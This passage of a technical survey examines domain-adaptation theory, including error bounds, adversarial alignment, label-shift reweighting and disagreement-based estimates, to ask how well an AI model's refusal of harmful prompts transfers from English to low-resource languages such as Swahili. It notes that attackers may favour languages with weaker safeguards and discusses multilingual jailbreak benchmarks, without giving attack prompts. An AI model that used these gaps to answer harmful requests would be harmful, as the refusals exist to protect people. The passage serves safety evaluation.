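A slightly different encoder would have worked. If it adds 1 to source inputs as before but maps each target input x to 2 − x, both domains are again uniform between 0 and 1, and the prompts to refuse now lie above ½ in both. The two encoders score the same under domain-adversarial training, because each allows zero source error and zero divergence. Even unlimited labelled English and unlabelled Swahili data would not be enough to tell which encoder works.

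So we need a reason to expect training to find the good encoder rather than the bad one. For a language model, pretraining is a plausible reason, since it may already have placed translations near each other. Results on images are also encouraging. Johansson and colleagues cite results for a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits overlaid with photographs. Its accuracy was above 55% without adaptation and above 80% when training also used unlabelled target images, compared with above 95% for training on target labels. The alignment must have matched most digits with the right counterparts, although nothing in the method guarantees this.

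### What an encoder can discard

The encoder in Zhao and colleagues' example keeps all the information within each domain but aligns the domains incorrectly. An encoder can also discard information needed to decide whether to refuse. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two coordinates, which we can read as a prompt's harmfulness and formality. The model should refuse whenever harmfulness is above zero. In the English data, all the harmful prompts are informal and all the harmless ones are formal. In the Swahili data, it is the other way round.

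Suppose half the prompts in each language are harmful. In English, the harmful prompts are all informal and the harmless ones all formal, while in Swahili this is reversed. An encoder that keeps only harmfulness has the same distribution in both languages and allows refusal without errors in either. An encoder that keeps only formality also has the same distribution in both, and the rule "refuse informal prompts" makes no errors in English, but it is wrong on every Swahili prompt. Covariate shift holds for the original prompts, and a perfect invariant representation exists, but the data give no reason to choose it over the formality encoder. The two languages lack overlap, because the English data contain no harmful formal prompts.

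Passing prompts through an encoder never raises the divergence term in the upper bound and never lowers λ*, because the classifiers that work through the encoder are a subset of the original ones. Domain-adversarial training therefore reduces the terms that a developer can observe, but it may also increase λ*, which is hidden from the developer.

Johansson and colleagues propose a different bound, which does not require the two distributions to match. Its first term is the source error, reweighted where the source data are dense enough to represent the target. The second term penalises target inputs that fall where source data are scarce. Both terms are observable. The third, which is unobservable, measures how much more the encoder's loss of information hurts target predictions than source predictions. It vanishes if the encoder is invertible, but an invertible encoder cannot create overlap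 that the original prompts lack. English and Amharic share hardly any strings, so an encoder must discard some information about the language to make them overlap, and nobody can confirm from unlabelled prompts that it discards nothing else.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, states a general impossibility result. Let A be a set of inputs that occur in the target domain but not the source domain. Two target problems can both fit the source data and still give opposite labels to every input in A. Any fixed rule is wrong about each of these inputs in one of the two problems, so its two target errors add up to at least the probability of A in the target domain. If A covers nearly all Amharic prompts, the rule has an error of about 50% or more on at least one of the two problems.

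This argument assumes that the labels on A could be anything, which is too pessimistic for refusal, because a faithful Amharic translation of a request for nerve gas should get the same answer as the original. But a learner can use that fact only if it has learned, from parallel text or pretraining, which Amharic prompts correspond to which English ones. Matching the overall distributions does not provide that information.

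### A lower bound from unequal labels

Matching can also fail when class proportions differ between source and target. Johansson and colleagues trained a classifier on all ten handwritten digits and removed digits one at a time from the unlabelled target set. Plain source training should have been a good baseline, because every digit left in the target set also occurred in the source set. The domain-adversarial model nevertheless got steadily worse as they removed more digits. When they kept its encoder and refitted only the final classifier on target labels, performance was almost as good as training on target labels throughout. This suggests that the encoder had kept the information needed to classify the digits and that the errors came from the classifier trained on source labels.

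Theorem 4.3 of Zhao and colleagues explains why some loss is unavoidable. Let Y_S and Y_T be the distributions of right answers in the two domains, and let Z_S and Z_T be the distributions of representations. Let d_JS be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. If the right answers are at least as far apart as the representations, then

ε_S(h∘g) + ε_T(h∘g) ≥ ½ · [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]²

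The proof bounds the distance between the distributions of right answers in the source and target domains by going through the model's answers in each. Within a domain, the distance between the right answers and the model's answers is at most the square root of the error. Across domains, the distance between the model's answers is at most the distance between the representations, because the answers depend only on the representations. If the representations match but the right answers have different distributions, the square roots of the two errors must add up to at least the distance between those distributions. Using a separate encoder for each domain does not help, since the proof involves only the resulting representations.

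Zhao and colleagues tested this on MNIST, USPS and SVHN, three collections of digit images in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In all four source–target pairs, DANN's target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The effect was stronger when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the MNIST source data.

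Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, report accuracies for a similar test. DANN averaged 93.15% on transfer between MNIST and USPS. When they kept only 30% of the source images from half of the classes, its accuracy fell to 83.24%. A model with no adaptation fell from 77.17% to 75.67%, so most of DANN's drop came from the alignment rather than from having less data. DANN still did better than no adaptation here, but on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in several styles, the same change left it about half a point ahead, at 51.83% against 51.34%.

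### Translation through a shared space

Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, prove a simpler bound for a related problem. Suppose a system translates German and Nepali into English through a shared representation. Let ε be the total variation between the two distributions of representations, and let E_G and E_N be the distributions of correct English translations in the German and Nepali data. Their Theorem 3.1 then gives

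Err(German → English) + Err(Nepali → English) ≥ d_TV(E_G, E_N) − ε

If the German data cover many subjects and the Nepali data are all sports reports, the correct English outputs have very different distributions. But identical representations produce identical distributions of outputs, so many of the outputs must be wrong. Unlimited data and computing power would not remove these errors, even though a perfect translator exists. For a system that translates among many languages, the error on the worst language pair is at least half the largest distance between two distributions of correct outputs, minus ε/2.

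Zhao, Hu and Risteski also prove a positive result. Suppose that all languages share a space of meanings, that meanings have the same distribution in every language, and that each language has its own invertible map from meanings to sentences. Correct English translations then have the same distribution whether the original was German or Nepali, so the lower bound is zero. Under some further smoothness conditions, a system can learn to translate between all pairs of languages from parallel text for only some of them, as long as those pairs form a connected network. For example, nine of the 45 possible pairs are enough to connect ten languages. The guarantee is weaker for languages joined by longer paths, because errors add up along the way.

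For refusal, the corresponding assumption is that people ask for the same things equally often in every language. A translated benchmark meets this assumption by construction, but real traffic probably does not, especially if attackers favour languages with weak safeguards.

### The lower bound for refusal

The proof for translation also works for refusal if we replace the output sentences with two decisions, "refuse" and "answer". Let p and q be the shares of English and Swahili prompts that are harmful, and let r_S and r_T be the shares that the model refuses. As before, ε without a subscript is the total variation distance between the English and Swahili representations.

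- |r_S − p| ≤ ε_S(h), because each mistake changes the share refused by at most one prompt.
- |r_T − q| ≤ ε_T(h), for the same reason.
- |r_S − r_T| ≤ ε, because the decision depends only on the representation.

The distance from p to q is at most the sum of these three distances, so

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ |p − q| − ε

Suppose that 2% of English prompts and 12% of Swahili prompts are harmful, and that the representations match exactly. The model then has to refuse the same share of prompts in both languages, and its two errors add up to at least 10%. Here is the best it can do at three refusal rates:

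| Share refused in both languages | Harmless English prompts refused | Harmful Swahili prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 83% |
| 7% | 5.1% | 42% |
| 12% | 10.2% | 0% |

A developer who tests only in English would choose the first row.

The Jensen–Shannon version is much weaker. The divergence between a 2% share and a 12% share is about 0.031, so by Theorem 4.3 the errors sum to at least about 1.5%. When representations match exactly, the Jensen–Shannon bound is never more than half of |p − q|. In the digit experiments, if the classes are otherwise equally common, removing 70% of the examples from half the classes gives a lower bound of about 3% from Jensen–Shannon and 27% from total variation. DANN's target error was only 17%, so its representations can't have been fully invariant unless its source error was at least about 10%.

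The 10-point gap is invented, but smaller gaps also matter. If 1.3% of prompts were harmful in one language and 4.0% in another, the same difference as between the platforms in ShareChat, a model with matched representations and no errors in the first language would miss at least two thirds of the harmful prompts in the second. Its total error in the second language could be as low as 2.7%.

Less complete alignment sacrifices less accuracy. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) studies which combinations of accuracy and invariance representations can achieve, and uses randomisation to construct intermediate combinations. It also shows that several existing algorithms do worse than the best available trade-off. In the refusal example, the lower bound disappears once ε reaches 0.10. At that point, the best possible discriminator would identify the language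 correctly 55% of the time on an equal mix of prompts.

Ordinary language models do not come close to matching representations across languages. Martins and Dunn could tell Portuguese sentences from their Spanish translations almost perfectly, even in the middle layer of a small Llama model. So ε is close to 1 even for two very similar languages, and the lower bound is negative unless p and q differ by almost 100 points. The theorem shows a problem with matching representations as a possible remedy, but it does not explain failures in models whose representations have not been matched.

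The bound applies only to a representation through which the whole decision passes, so it might not apply to a language model even if one hidden state is successfully aligned across languages. Researchers often look at the hidden state of a prompt's last token, but later layers can also use the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the decision may depend on language information that the last token no longer carries. Zhao, Hu and Risteski describe a similar way around their theorem, which is to give the decoder the original sentence as well as the shared representation.

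On translated benchmarks such as MultiJail, the same share of prompts needs refusing in each language (p = q), so the lower bound is zero whatever the value of ε and can't account for the failures. The one-dimensional counterexample is a better guide to them. Half of the prompts in each of its domains need refusing, so the bound is zero there too, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, even though every classifier's errors on the two domains add up to 1.

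### Aligning each class separately

The obvious reply is to align harmful prompts with harmful prompts and harmless prompts with harmless ones, leaving their proportions alone. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the resulting condition generalized label shift:

P_S(z | y) = P_T(z | y) for every label y

Ordinary label shift requires the original prompts to meet the same condition, which English and Amharic data could not do. Generalized label shift applies the condition only to representations. Unlike full invariance, it allows a perfect classifier when p and q differ.

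This condition would be very useful for refusal because any classifier on z would then have the same miss rate and the same over-refusal rate in both languages, whatever share of prompts is harmful in each. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, in that case, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source miss rate or twice the source over-refusal rate, whichever is larger. If a model misses 10% of harmful English prompts and refuses 2% of harmless ones, its overall error rates in English and the target language would add up to at most 20%.

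They also give a bound for when the condition fails. With two classes, the gap between source and target error is at most

2 · |p − q| · B + 2 · Δ

where B is the larger of the miss rate and the over-refusal rate in the source language, and Δ is the largest difference between the languages in either rate. B is easy to measure in English. But Δ includes the difference in attack success rates, which is what we wanted to predict.

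Aligning each class directly requires target labels, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight the source data to match the target's class proportions. In the example where 2% of English prompts and 12% of Swahili prompts are harmful, each harmful English prompt gets a weight of 6 and each harmless one about 0.9. Domain-adversarial training then matches the Swahili prompts to this reweighted English set.

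The weights depend on q, which the method estimates from the model's own decisions. Suppose again that the model misses 10% of harmful English prompts and refuses 2% of harmless ones. If the same rates hold in Swahili, the share refused is

r_T = 0.90 · q + 0.02 · (1 − q)

A refusal rate of 12.56% then gives the correct value, q = 12%. But if the model misses half of the harmful Swahili prompts, it refuses only 7.76% of prompts, and the formula gives q = 6.5%. The method would put too little weight on harmful prompts in the languages where the model fails to recognise them.

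Further training may not correct the mistake. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that if source error is zero and some set of weights makes the source data match the target, the estimate returns those weights even if they are wrong. Matching the reweighted distributions does guarantee generalized label shift if each class occupies its own region of the representation space, and the same region in both languages. For refusal, this assumes that harmful Swahili prompts already lie in the same region as harmful English ones. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) makes the related criticism that learning the representation and the weights together raises doubts about whether the data can identify the model.

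Reweighting also does not fix the one-dimensional counterexample. Both classes are equally common in both domains, so all the weights are 1 and the method reduces to ordinary domain-adversarial training. Reweighting has no effect on a translated benchmark either, because the class proportions are the same in each language. Translation pairs are more informative, because a developer can align each Swahili prompt with its English original, as some safety training methods do. If translation preserves the right answer, aligning every pair also aligns the classes.

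### How well reweighting works

In the original experiments, the reweighted version of DANN beat standard DANN on all 100 tasks made from subsets of MNIST and USPS, by 6.55 points on average. The gain was larger when the class proportions differed more. On the digit task where DANN had fallen to 83.24%, using the true weights only in the discriminator's loss raised accuracy to 94.41%, while using them only in the classifier's loss raised it to just 84.52%. This is strong evidence that matching the wrong proportions had caused most of the drop in accuracy.

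However, Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. Choosing that point requires target labels, and reporting only the best accuracy hides some of the late decline that their theory predicts. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) criticise this practice in *RLSbench* and ran a larger comparison of 13 methods on 560 pairs of source and target data. One of their 14 datasets was for detecting toxic comments. Popular adaptation methods often beat plain source training when the class proportions stayed the same, but fell below it when the proportions changed severely. The reweighted version of one adversarial method also often failed to beat source training.

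Garg and colleagues had more success with a simple fix that works with almost any adaptation method. In each round of training, it balances the source classes and resamples the target data so that the predicted classes are equally common. After training, it adjusts the classifier to the estimated target proportions. This often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the proportions changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when they stayed the same. The fix still relies on the model's predictions in the target domain, so a model that mistakes a harmful Swahili prompt for a harmless one would put it in the wrong group when balancing the data.

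### Later analysis of invariance

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that aligning the classes and aligning the whole distributions are incompatible when class proportions differ. With two classes the proof takes one line. Suppose harmful prompts have distribution A in both languages and harmless prompts have distribution B. The overall distributions then differ by

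[pA + (1 − p)B] − [qA + (1 − q)B] = (p − q)(A − B)

The total variation between the languages is zero only if p = q or A = B, and if A = B the representation can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. If A and B don't overlap, the total variation is |p − q|. A perfect classifier is then possible in both languages, so the lower bound for refusal can't be improved in general. Adding a standard discriminator to a method that aligns the classes would pull the encoder away from this solution.

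They also prove that no encoder can fully correct label shift by itself, since changing the representation of a prompt doesn't change how many prompts are harmful. They conclude that correction needs both class alignment and reweighting. For refusal, whether reweighting is needed depends on the goal. If the representations of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, the threshold that minimises total error depends on q, so a developer has to estimate q. But a developer who wants to keep the miss rate below a fixed limit can choose a threshold in English, and class alignment alone is enough to give the same miss rate in Swahili.

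Luo and Ren also argue that class alignment is necessary for the same labelling rule to hold in both domains. Their theorem assumes that the distance between the two domains' representations is no larger than the difference between their class proportions. A translated benchmark has identical class proportions in both languages, so there the theorem covers only fully invariant encoders. It does not apply to ordinary language models, whose representations of the two languages are far apart. Refusal also does not require class alignment of the full hidden state. A fixed shift between languages that leaves the harmfulness score unchanged breaks the alignment but does not change any refusals.

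## Whether the bounds can be computed for real models

An upper bound on refusal error in Swahili would be useful if a developer could compute it from labelled English prompts and unlabelled Swahili ones, and if the result were well below 1. Few published bounds can be computed this way for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 bounds. According to their table, 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, usually λ* or something similar, and none of the original papers had computed its whole bound.

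Two of the three remaining bounds use measures of sampling error that are infeasible to compute for neural networks, and replacing those measures with the VC dimension usually makes the bound too large to be informative. The third uses PAC-Bayes analysis, which Breitholtz and Johansson then applied to the other approaches.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and their priors

A VC bound has to hold for every classifier in H, including ones that training would never produce. A PAC-Bayes bound covers the average error of classifiers drawn at random from a distribution ρ, called the posterior. For a neural network, ρ is usually a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The developer also chooses a second distribution π, the prior, without looking at the data used to compute the bound. With m labelled examples from a single domain, a fixed γ between 0 and 1, and probability at least 1 − δ,

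R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) / γ + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)] / [2γ(1 − γ)m]

Here R(ρ) is the average true error, R̂(ρ) is the average error on the sample, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If ρ and π are normal distributions with the same variance in every direction, KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice that variance.

Suppose m is 10,000, δ is 0.05 and γ is ½. A KL of 100 adds only 0.02 to the bound, but a KL of 5,000 adds 1, which makes the bound vacuous however well the network does on its training data. Training quickly moves a network far from its random starting weights, so a prior centred on those weights gives a very large KL.

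Data-dependent priors reduce the KL by using some of the training data to choose π. Breitholtz and Johansson did this in four steps:

1. Set aside a random share of the labelled source data, such as 30%.
2. Train the network on that share for one epoch, and centre the prior on the resulting weights.
3. Continue training on all the source data for five epochs, and centre the posterior on the final weights.
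4. Compute the bound using only the data not set aside in step 1.

The posterior can depend on all of the data, but the prior can't depend on the examples in step 4. Setting aside more data for the prior brings it closer to the posterior but leaves fewer examples for computing the bound. In their experiments, setting aside a very large share made the bounds worse.

### Results on two image tasks

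Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. In the first, a network has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the images mix plain digits with digits overlaid on photographs. In the source data, 1/12 of the zeros have photographic backgrounds, and the share rises by 1/12 with each digit. The target data are the remaining images. The second task is to recognise chest X-rays with no disease finding. The source data are one hospital dataset plus 20% of another, and the target data are the remaining 80% of the second dataset.

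In both tasks, no image is more than about 11 times as common in the target as in the source. This largest ratio, β, matters because the importance-weighted bound is

R_T(ρ) ≤ R̂_w(ρ) / γ + β · [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)] / [2γ(1 − γ)m]

where R̂_w is the source error after giving each example a weight of p_T(x) / p_S(x). With β at 11, the KL of 100 that added 0.02 before now adds 0.23.

| Bound | How it handles the shift | Needs target labels? | Result with data-dependent priors |
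|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds the change in how often two random classifiers disagree, and the change in how often both are wrong | Yes | Tightest on both tasks |
| Importance-weighted | Reweights each source example | No | Close second |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies a source error term by β | No | Generally looser than the first two |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Adds a distance between the two sets of images | No | Dominated early in training by that distance |

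Without data-dependent priors, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks. With these priors, some fell below 1. The paper reports the final values only in bar charts, so they can't be compared exactly with the target errors. The importance-weighted bound was the tightest that a developer could compute without target labels.

The conditions were favourable because the authors had built the mixtures themselves and so knew the correct weights, which a developer would normally have to estimate. The guarantee also applies to the average classifier drawn from ρ, not to the one a developer would deploy. Even with known weights, the bounds were no use for deciding when to stop training, because they were not lowest when target error was lowest. They tended to be lower for architectures that performed better, but the authors consider this inconclusive.

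### Importance weighting between languages

Importance weights are undefined for inputs that never occur in the source domain. Breitholtz notes in *Towards practical and provable domain adaptation* (2023) that a single such input makes the bound vacuous. Almost every Amharic prompt would be such an input if prompts are represented as raw text.

A developer could instead assume overlap between hidden states, but this is a strong assumption. Suppose a linear probe labels 99% of Swahili hidden states as Swahili, and also 1% of English ones. Hidden states that it labels as Swahili are then 99 times as common in the target as in the source, so β is at least 99. With the same m, δ, γ and KL as before, the second term of the bound is at least 2.0. Only about 100 of 10,000 labelled English prompts would fall in that region, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on them. These prompts might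 also be unusual, such as ones that mix the two languages.

This problem is worse in high dimensions. Breitholtz and Johansson cite a result that the overlap between two normal distributions disappears in high dimensions, even when their means differ only slightly. For example, if the means for two languages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 2,048 independent entries, a linear classifier can tell the languages apart with an error of about 1.2%.

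Reducing the hidden state to a harmfulness score restores overlap, but the covariate shift assumption may then fail, as it does in the worked example used for the upper bounds. Even with perfect weights, importance weighting would estimate the target error in that example at about 13%, when it is actually 29%. This happens because the method treats a harmful Swahili prompt with a low score like the English prompts with that score, most of which are harmless. If refusals fail this way in practice, importance weighting is most misleading in the cases where we need it.

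### Disagreement discrepancy

Another approach avoids density ratios and looks for a plausible labelling rule under which the model would do badly. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy between classifiers h and h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

This is how much more often they disagree on target inputs than on source inputs. If h′ were the true labelling rule y*, Δ would be the increase in the model's error, so

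ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*)

We don't know y* on the target domain. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a "critic" h′ to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data. They assume that the critic they find has a discrepancy at least as large as that of the true rule. With n_S source and n_T target examples held out from training the critic, the bound is then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)]

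where hats mark sample estimates. The HΔH-divergence considers every pair of classifiers, but this bound fixes one of them as the model in use. It also has a much smaller sampling term. With 315 prompts per language and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.15, compared with 0.92 for the earlier bound even when H contained only thresholds.

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They argue that it is still easier to assess than the hidden conditions behind other methods, because it concerns whether a simple critic can find at least as much extra error as exists.

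They tested the method on 11 image datasets, with critics that used either the network's full features or only its output scores, called logits. These are the results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods:

| Method | Mean absolute error of estimate | Shifts where true error stayed within the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30% |
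| Confidence optimal transport | 0.069 | 26% |
| Disagreement, full features | 0.281 | 100% |
| Disagreement, logits | 0.150 | 99% |
| Disagreement, logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 76% |

The confidence-based methods were closer on average, but they usually underestimated the error, and by more as the true error increased. For safety, I would prefer the bound that is 15 points too high to an estimate that is usually too low.

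### Disagreement discrepancy for refusal

A developer could run the method on refusal as follows:

1. Collect labelled English prompts and unlabelled Swahili prompts, and record which ones the model refuses.
2. Train a linear critic on the hidden states to match the model's decisions in English and reverse them in Swahili. With two classes, this is ordinary logistic regression with the Swahili decisions flipped.
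3. On held-out prompts, add the English error, the critic's discrepancy and the sampling term.

The method works without labels for which Swahili prompts are harmful, but a person or program still has to recognise refusals in Swahili. The model itself does not have to be a linear classifier.

Critics with access to the full hidden state are too powerful to give a useful bound. Suppose a linear classifier can identify the language and roughly reproduce the model's English decisions. Adding a large multiple of the language direction to the classifier's score then gives a critic that roughly matches the model in English but classifies every Swahili prompt as "refuse". Its discrepancy is about the share of Swahili prompts that the model answers. Another critic can classify every Swahili prompt as "answer", with a discrepancy of about the share that the model refuses. One of these shares is at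 least half, so the bound is at least about 50% for any such model. In the worked example, where the model answers 77% of target prompts, the bound is at least 0.84.

If the critics are only thresholds on the harmfulness score, the best one in the worked example is "always refuse", with a discrepancy of 0.22. Adding the source error of 0.07 gives a bound of 0.29, which equals the true target error. The HΔH bound was 0.57.

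This is less impressive than it looks, because the discrepancy of "always refuse" is just the fall in the refusal rate, from 45% in the source language to 23% in the target language. In the example, the whole fall comes from harmful prompts, because over-refusal and the share of harmful prompts stay the same. The bound could be far too low if either changed.

In the earlier example of matched representations, 2% of English prompts and 12% of Swahili prompts are harmful. No critic can disagree with the model more often in Swahili than in English, so the largest discrepancy is zero. A model with no English errors would get a bound of zero, apart from sampling error, although its Swahili error would be at least 10%. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted a related failure for domain-adversarial training, which limits how large the discrepancy can get. With this training, the share of shifts where the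 logit version gave a valid bound fell from 99% to 75%.

A developer should therefore compare the results from both kinds of critic. If the score-only bound is low and the full-state bound is high, the conclusion depends on whether the hidden state contains information relevant to refusal that the score leaves out, and the developer can't determine that from unlabelled prompts.

*ODD* (2025) tightens the method by stopping the critic from disagreeing unnecessarily where the domains overlap. In tests on two-dimensional synthetic data, this greatly increased agreement on target inputs when overlap was high. It would probably help little with full hidden states, where English and Swahili hardly overlap.

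### Agreement on the line

A third approach gives an estimate instead of a bound. Across many models, plotting accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on new data often gives points close to a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that, for neural networks, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

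Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, which makes the relationship straighter. The assumption is that the same a and b work in both of these equations:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

The original paper doesn't claim that this is universal. Language models are especially difficult because fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may make the same mistakes, and so agree on the new data more often than their accuracy justifies.

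*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this with fine-tuned models including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Copies of one base model followed the pattern reliably only if their final layers started from different random weights. On a shift from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, to questions about Amazon reviews, the average relative error of the prediction was 6.3% with different random final layers, 10.3% when only the order of the training data differed, and 16.2% when only the subset of training data differed.

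Combining several base models also worked. With both sources of variety, the method's relative errors were 2.1% to 2.9% on one shift between sentence-comparison datasets and 1.6% to 6.6% on four question-answering shifts. These figures exclude shifts where the agreement points did not lie close to a line, but a developer can check for this without labels. The main language tests used only English text, so they provide little evidence about changes of language.

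To try this on refusal, a developer could train a group of guard models on labelled English prompts, using several base models and randomly initialized final layers. The developer would then measure how often each pair of guards agrees on English prompts and on unlabelled Swahili prompts, and fit the line to these agreement rates. For example, if a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, a guard with 95% accuracy in English should have about 85% accuracy in Swahili.

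The method is less suitable for existing chat models. The 2024 paper found it unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and did not study long-form generation. The method could also fail for guards if they all share a weakness from pretraining. In the extreme case, every guard would classify every Swahili prompt as harmless, so they would agree perfectly while missing every harmful prompt. The method also predicts only overall accuracy, not the miss rate.

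### A linear theory of safety drift

None of the studies above computed a bound on refusal error in an unseen language. Two theories from 2026 directly address multilingual alignment, but they answer different questions.

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, ask why a refusal score changes when someone translates a prompt, and whether a new way of reading the score could fix it. They group each prompt with translations that people have checked and that should get the same decision. They then assume that the hidden state at a chosen layer is a sum of feature directions, plus a small error:

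hidden state = W · z(x) + e(x)

The columns of W are the directions, and z(x) gives each feature's activation. The model refuses when the hidden state's score under a linear readout u is above some threshold.

If the error e(x) is zero, the change in score between a prompt x and its translation x′ is exactly

(Wᵀu) · [z(x) − z(x′)]

The score is therefore the same for every translation if and only if Wᵀu is perpendicular to every difference between translations. An error of up to η can change the result by up to 2η times the length of u. These statements are exact for the assumed model, but whether that model describes a real language model well must be tested empirically.

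The theory distinguishes three regimes:

- **Clean separation.** The current reader responds to language, but another reader could detect harmfulness and ignore language. Changing the reader is enough.
- **A safety signal inside the nuisance span.** The harmfulness direction is a combination of the directions that vary with language. No linear reader can respond to harmfulness and ignore all of those directions, so the developer has to change the representation.
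- **Separation only by a high-norm reader.** A suitable reader exists, but it has such large weights that it also amplifies errors in the hidden state.

An example with one harmfulness direction and one language direction, separated by an angle θ, shows how these regimes are related. Suppose the reader must give a score of 1 to a unit step in the harmfulness direction. The shortest reader whose score does not change along the language direction has length 1/sin θ. This length is 1 when the directions are perpendicular and 10 when they are about 6° apart, so hidden-state errors have ten times the effect at 6°. No such reader exists when θ is 0°.

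The second regime does not imply that λ* is large. A rule can make the right decision in both languages without giving both prompts the same score, as long as the scores stay on the same side of the threshold. Ahnouch and Elaachak make this distinction, and they also give a formula for the chance of refusing only in English when the change in score is random and normally distributed. If the average of the English and translated scores is m₀ above the threshold and the change has standard deviation σ, the chance is Φ(−2m₀/σ), which is 2.3% when m₀ = σ. This assumes that translation doesn't lower the score on average. If it lowers the score by σ on average, the chance rises to 16%.

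Most of the experiments use synthetic data that satisfy the model's assumptions. In these, the theory's measure of the best achievable separation had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the drift that remained after repair. The one real multilingual encoder tested fell into the third regime. The reader that completely ignored language did harm on new data, while a compromise chosen on validation data did not.

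This could help a developer diagnose a failure that has already been found. It requires more than unlabelled Swahili prompts, because it needs matched translations and an estimate of the feature directions. It also doesn't estimate how often real Swahili prompts would cause a failure.

### A theory of preference adaptation

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) studies how to adapt a model to a new language with a small number of human judgements about which of two answers is preferred. The method uses other languages to find starting weights from which one step of training works well on average, then continues training in the target language.

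The theory assumes that preferences depend linearly on fixed features of the prompt and answer, that the data cover all of those features, and that languages push the weights in sufficiently similar directions. Under these assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to the best starting weights. The remaining distance is proportional to σ, which here measures how much languages differ.

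They then compare the number of training steps needed to get near the best weights for the target language. For small enough step sizes, they state that their method saves at least

[1 / (2ημ)] · ln[R · μ / (2σ²)]

steps compared with a model that has seen no preference data from other languages. η is the learning rate, μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and R is how far the ordinary model's preference loss is above the best possible. If ημ = 0.01 and the quantity inside the logarithm is 10, the saving is about 115 steps.

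The proof doesn't quite establish this minimum saving, because it subtracts the number of steps sufficient for one method from the number sufficient for the other. The ordinary model might need far fewer steps than its sufficient number, which would make the true saving smaller. The formula is better read as a comparison of two worst-case guarantees.

Even a correct version would describe only how quickly training reduces a preference loss, assuming target-language judgements are available. It would not bound refusal error or show how the model behaves in Swahili before that training, or how many harmful prompts the model still answers afterwards.

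The experiments test instruction following, and a reward model judges the answers. With only 100 target-language judgements, the method improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. With 40,000 judgements, the 7.1-billion-parameter model BLOOM did 2 to 3 points better in French, Catalan and Romanian when it was simply trained on several languages before the target one. Lin and colleagues warn that their approach may carry the safety standards of high-resource languages into languages where those standards may not be appropriate. In the terms of the bounds, that would be conditional shift, which faster adaptation doesn't solve.

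## What predicts cross-lingual transfer in ordinary language tasks

Researchers have more experience predicting how well a model will do ordinary tasks in a new language than bounding its refusal error. These tasks include labelling parts of speech, classifying topics and answering questions. Researchers mostly study zero-shot transfer, where a model learns a task from labelled examples in a source language and then does it in a target language for which it has seen none. If the distance between languages predicted the loss of accuracy well, a developer could look up how far Swahili is from English and get some idea of how badly refusal would transfer.

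### Early studies of language distance

Many of these distances come from URIEL, a database that describes languages by their grammar, sounds, family and location. Syntactic distance measures differences in grammatical features such as word order, and genetic distance measures separation in the language family tree.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, combined six URIEL distances with word overlap, dataset size and lexical variety in a system called LangRank. They trained it on transfer scores from other languages, then used it to rank possible source languages for a language it had not seen. On a scale where 100 means a perfect top three, LangRank scored 65.0 for parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence), and the best single predictor, word overlap, scored 52.3. For part-of-speech tagging, LangRank scored only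 28.9 and the best single predictor, geographic distance, only 15.7. Syntactic distance did surprisingly badly for two grammatical tasks, scoring 22.9 for parsing and 4.1 for tagging.

Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*, found that multilingual models transferred much less well to distant languages and to languages with little pretraining text. Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023), in *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained mBERT, an early multilingual model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using each of 15 languages in turn and testing on the rest. Across all language pairs, the correlation between distance and accuracy was weak, from −0.17 to −0.34 depending on how distance was measured. With English as the only training language, it was between −0.49 and −0.74, and syntactic distance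 was the strongest predictor.

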